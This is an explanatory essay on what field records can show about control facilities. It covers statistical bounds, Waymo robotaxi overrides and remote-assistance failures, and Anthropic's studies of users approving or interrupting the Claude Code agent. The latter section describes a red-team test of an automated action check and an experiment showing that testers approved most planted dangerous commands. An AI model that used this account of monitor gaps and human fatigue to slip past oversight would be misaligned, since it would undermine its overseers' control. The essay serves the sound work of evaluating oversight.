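An evaluator who predicts future surprises from past incidents relies on the field record, the log of how people used a control facility in real operation and what happened as a result. Two calculations help her judge how much the record can support. The 3/*n* rule puts an upper bound on how often the facility might fail when the record shows no failures in *n* uses, and the Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has logged.

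### A clean record

Suppose the delivery robot's override has worked every time so far. If it fails with probability *p* at each use, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, because any higher failure rate would make such a long clean run unlikely. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so

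*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean uses | Failure rate they still allow | Time to collect them at three uses a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 months |
| 300 | 1% | 8 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 83 years |

The override's true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, but the record is too short to show it. A single failure in 300 uses would raise the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The rule assumes that the uses are independent, that the chance of failure stays the same, and that somebody would notice a failure. The Lion Air crew's trim corrections, for example, would count as more than 20 clean uses, although they were all responses to one fault.

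How much a test proves depends on whether its attempts are independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside firm attacked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, while an automated check reviewed the agent's actions. The firm tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be at most about 0.4 percent. But if an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the test amounts to only 72 attempts, and the limit rises to about 4 percent. Attackers also learn, so future attacks may differ from those tested.

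After a software update, strictly speaking, only the uses since the update count as evidence. Three clean uses in the following month could not rule out a failure rate as high as 63 percent (calculated exactly, because the 3/*n* approximation is too rough for so few uses). The company can still count earlier uses if it can show that the update didn't change the relevant parts, but that requires knowledge of the software rather than a longer log. The same applies to the robot's first winter or its first week in a new city.

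### From a billion hours to 271 million miles

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained why this approach is infeasible for systems that must be extremely reliable. Designers of critical aircraft functions aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through operation alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that someone who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing should give roughly even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing.

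Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

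Ten years later, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has covered almost exactly that distance. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even over that distance, deaths are too rare to be the best measure, but crashes that cause a serious injury are more common. Waymo's cars had about 3 of these, while its benchmark for human drivers predicts about 58. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so this is strong evidence that the cars were in fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have been on the same streets.

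The record is much weaker evidence for anything outside those streets. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, for instance. The company also keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past driving, as the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer points out in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. We also can't tell from the crash rate what the company's remote staff contributed, for the reason given earlier about overrides and accident rates.

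### Ten thousand construction zones a day

A machine can have a good average record and still fail often in one situation. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same there on 19 April, according to Neowin. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports seven further incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. Waymo suspended its freeway service on 19 May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles.

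The company said at the time that its cars safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). Over the 39 days from the first incident to the suspension, that comes to about 390,000 trips through construction zones, or one incident for every 30,000. But most construction zones are not closed freeways. If only 130 of those trips involved a closed freeway (an invented figure), the cars failed on 10 percent of them. An evaluator can't work out the failure rate at closed freeways without knowing how often the cars met one, and she can learn very little about it from thousands of uneventful trips through roadworks on city streets.

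The five incidents on one day are also unlikely to be independent. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same kind of sign, so independent evidence accumulates much more slowly than the fleet's miles.

Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars still kept entering active construction zones. On 5 November, three of them drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused the service nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

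To show that a fix works, the company needs the updated cars to encounter closures and handle them without failing. If they met 30 closed ramps and avoided every one, they could still fail at one in ten. Waiting for 300 such encounters with passengers on board would be hard to defend, so test tracks and simulators are better suited here, since an evaluator can close as many ramps as she likes. She also no longer has to guess what to stage, because closures are now a familiar kind of event.

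### The next kind of event

The 3/*n* rule concerns a facility that keeps facing the same mix of situations. To judge how complete that mix is, an evaluator can use a method that Alan Turing devised for wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. She sorts the interventions in the log by kind and counts the kinds that occurred exactly once:

chance that the next intervention is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁/*N*

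Here *N* is the number of interventions and *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen once. With 2,000 interventions and 60 kinds seen once, the estimate is 3 percent.

This works because the next intervention is in much the same position as each one already in the log. If we remove each of the 2,000 interventions in turn and compare it with the rest, 60 have no other of the same kind. The chance that the next intervention will be of a new kind is therefore about 60 in 2,000, or 3%. If another 20 kinds occurred exactly twice, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way.

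The estimate depends on how people sort the events. If staff file a fallen tree, a parade and a burst water main under "road blocked", fewer kinds of event will occur only once, and the estimate will fall even though new situations are no less likely. The evaluator should fix the categories before counting. The estimate also leaves out any new problem in which nobody intervened.

The method also assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company spreads to 15 American cities and beyond, its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. An estimate from Phoenix would probably be too low for a city with snow and trams. To check for such changes, an evaluator can make an estimate at the start of each month and compare it with the share of interventions that turn out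 to be new. If she expects 3 percent and finds 9, the old record is no longer a good guide.

The 3 percent figure doesn't measure how serious the new events will be or how well people will handle them. The log can help estimate how well people will handle them, because every kind of event in it was once new. Suppose operators succeeded in 1,960 of the 2,000 interventions (98 percent), but in only 120 of their first encounters with the log's 150 kinds of event (80 percent). The 80 percent rate is a much better guide to the next new event. It may still be too optimistic, since many of the first encounters were with common kinds of event, which may have been easier. An event that is new to the log may also be one the designers foresaw, so she should compare the new kinds with the designers' sealed list if they made one.

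Outsiders can rarely do either calculation for robotaxis. US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote operators step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

### When every car asks at once

Waymo's cars get help from people through remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car sends a question when it needs information, and a remote agent answers. The agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

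On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, however, a car would ask an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) described what happened this time:

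- From noon, the cars met dark signals and for several hours had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back, because its own depots had lost power.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or sending them back.

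The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could usually handle one. The agents could also handle a single request about one. The system failed when the same problem led hundreds of cars to request help at once.

An invented example shows why ordinary use gives no warning of this. Suppose 20 agents serve 829 cars, the number Waymo had in the affected area at some point that day. If each car needs help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, an average of about eight need it at any moment. The chance that more than 20 need help at once is less than 1 in 5,000, so the company seems to have plenty of staff.

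Now suppose a power cut makes the cars send 50 questions a minute, and each takes an agent half a minute to answer. The 20 agents can answer 40 a minute, so the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes, even though every agent is working as fast and as accurately as usual. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new questions, but by then much of the fleet is standing still.

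Thirty thousand good answers on ordinary days would put an upper limit of 0.01 percent on the failure rate, but only for ordinary days. The record included no clean uses during a citywide power cut. To learn how the facility copes with a surge, an evaluator has to count surges, and there may be only one every few years.

The waiting cars also made matters worse for each other and for the city. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to fix if remote staff handle each car separately. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). That could have slowed the replies from remote staff, although Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. In a real disaster, the event that makes cars need help could easily also prevent them from contacting remote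 staff.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 pm, not all of them at dark signals. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, a figure that would include a car that blocked a junction for forty minutes before driving away. The company knew of only two cases in which first responders had moved a car by hand. But the head of the city's emergency department, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing that responders had to move many of the stalled cars, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Her staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. An evaluator who had only the company's log would have missed much of the burden on everyone else.

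Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's changes fit that description. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now sets off an internal alert. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, and cars that receive this information can cross without sending a question first.

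The second change eliminates the queue by removing an approval step, so the harm it does depends on how often the agents used to tell cars to wait. If they told the cars to go ahead 9,999 times in 10,000, the change does little harm to the city. If they quite often told a car to wait, the cars will now make the mistakes the agents used to prevent, and on the most chaotic streets. Waymo could estimate the harm from its log of the agents' answers.

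The change also applies only to dark signals. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power. Remote assistance may have played no part, but this was another case of many cars getting into trouble together, and the cause was unrelated to traffic lights. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A company could provide some of that proof through drills in which it sends its agents several times the usual number of recorded questions, disconnects some of the agents, and measures how long cars would have to wait for answers.

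The closed freeways in Phoenix caused the opposite problem. Waymo said its cars did not recognise the closure signs, and a car that detects nothing wrong has no trigger for requesting help. A system that depends on the machine to request help can therefore fail because it gets too many requests or none, and only the first failure shows up in a log of requests.

### What would have happened otherwise

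Even a complete log does not show what would have happened in the same situation without the control facility. Waymo says in a footnote to its filing that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews each stop. The records from the deployments of Electric Elves and NASA's life-support software also lack this comparison.

Remote help can also cause harm. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. SFist mentions a passenger's video showing that a remote operator had taken over a car before it drove through cones on a freeway in May. The operator may have caused the problem, failed to prevent it or had nothing to do with it. There are three main ways to find out what a facility contributed.

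The evaluator can replay the recorded situation in a simulator without the intervention. This puts nobody at risk, and she can repeat it for every intervention in the log. Replay works best when the outcome follows within seconds and depends mostly on the machine. If an operator stopped a delivery robot just before a kerb, a simulator can probably show whether the robot would have stopped anyway. Replay is much less reliable when other people would have reacted, because somebody has to model their behaviour, such as how a cyclist rides near a robot that did not stop. The evaluator can test the simulator on cases where nobody intervened and she knows the outcome. But if the designers did not anticipate the kind of event being replayed, the simulator may still lack whatever made it unusual.

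In a staggered introduction, a company gives a new override to some depots now and to others later, in random order. Suppose harmful incidents fall from 12 to 6 per 10,000 trips at the depots that have it, and from 12 to 10 at the depots still waiting, perhaps because the weather improved. The override then probably prevented about 4 incidents per 10,000 trips, not 6. Every depot gets the override in the end, and the delay may be unavoidable anyway. But a company may have only a few depots, so one unusual event at one of them can distort the comparison. Staff may also pass on what they have learned to a depot that is still waiting.

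Random withholding would give the clearest answer. The software would make the facility unavailable in a random share of the situations in which somebody tries to use it, and with enough cases the two groups would differ only in whether it was available. This is plainly unacceptable for an emergency stop, however valuable the data, because the operator may be trying to stop a robot from hitting a child. A company could reasonably withhold a convenience, such as a shortcut for rescheduling deliveries, or randomly assign operators to one of two overrides that it believes are equally safe. It would need the consent of anyone put at risk and a rule for stopping early if one group did worse.

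A gentler method is to let every operator keep the override and randomise a reminder instead. Suppose half of the operators, chosen at random, get a message to check the camera whenever a robot slows down unexpectedly. They intervene in 60 percent of these situations, compared with 40 percent for the other operators, and harm occurs in 8 percent instead of 10. Per 100 situations, the reminders led to 20 more interventions and prevented 2 cases of harm, so about one extra intervention in ten prevented harm. This estimate assumes that the reminders reduced harm only by prompting interventions, and it applies only to interventions that a reminder can prompt.

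None of these methods produces many unforeseen events. If a company had 2,000 interventions a year and 3 percent were of a new kind, it would have about 60 to study. Two groups of 30 would barely be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 60 to 90 percent.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Coding agents provide far more data than robots because millions of people supervise them every day. Until recently, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, such as running a command. Users could also turn on full auto-approval and could interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed.

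| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic believes that experienced users have changed how they supervise. A beginner who approves every action has already had the chance to object, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting are consistent with this. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions were by users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

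Anthropic also cautions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions. It adds that part of the change may just be people finding the setting they prefer, since the default was to approve everything by hand. Comparing beginners with veterans is also difficult because people who disliked or distrusted the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

Among the company's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall does not necessarily mean that staff were less alert, since a better agent gives people fewer reasons to intervene.

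In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. That rate could reflect justified trust, fatigue or good design, but it does not show which. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9 percent.

Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The evaluators therefore knew the right answer to that request, which they couldn't have learned from a log of ordinary approvals.

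| Explanation | What it predicts | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | People approve routine commands and stop dangerous ones | Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands |
| Fatigue | People stop fewer dangerous commands as requests pile up | About 17% early in a session, about 5% after 50 or more requests |
| Good design | People object where their judgement is useful | Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of its single requests |

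Trust in the agent may have been reasonable, but the testers were not checking closely enough to justify their approvals. Fatigue is part of the reason, but it can't be the main one, because testers already missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session. The decline may also have occurred because testers who clicked through requests quickly were more likely to reach 50 of them, unless the vendor chose the moment at random.

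The rejected plans suggest that the form of the request matters. A user can compare a plan with what she wants, whereas a single command may mean little by itself. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39 percent is not a rate of errors caught. Planting a dangerous step in a plan would show whether people catch more errors when reviewing plans than when reviewing single commands.

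The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with the automated check. But 13.6 percent is so low that real users could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. A control facility needs people to catch what the check misses. Of the 116 commands that the check let through, testers stopped 6, or about 5 percent. They stopped 137 of the 937 that it blocked, or about 15 percent. The testers did worse on the commands for which a human backup would have been most useful, perhaps because the commands that the check let through also looked harmless to them. Adding the testers to the check would have raised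 the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have had different kinds of work.

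Since 14 August, the automated check has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Users on those plans now approve far fewer actions, so they control a running agent mainly by interrupting it. The evidence on interruptions covers only how often people interrupt and why, and includes no test like the planted commands. Experienced users might interrupt 9 percent of turns because they catch most serious mistakes, or they might catch only one in ten and often interrupt out of impatience. An evaluator could find out by planting a visible but harmless mistake at a random point in a long run and recording how many beginners and experienced users stop the agent before it finishes. If experienced users caught more of the mistakes than beginners, and caught as many in the third hour as in the first, Anthropic's account of active monitoring would have much better support.
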